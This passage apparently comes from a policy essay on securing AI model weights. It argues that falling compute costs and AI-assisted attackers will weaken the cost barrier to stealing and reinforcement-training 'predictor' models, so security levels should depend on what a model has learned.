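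This protection is likely to weaken. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the cost of RL fell at the same rate, the $3.8 million run would cost less than $500,000 after two years. IFP also expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, and those models could reduce the number of engineers a thief needs.

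A developer therefore shouldn't choose a lower security level for a model just because it is a predictor. The level should depend mainly on what the model has learned and what an agent could do with that knowledge. If a predictor has learned dangerous information that open models lack, the relevant attackers are mostly governments, which could easily afford even $40 million.
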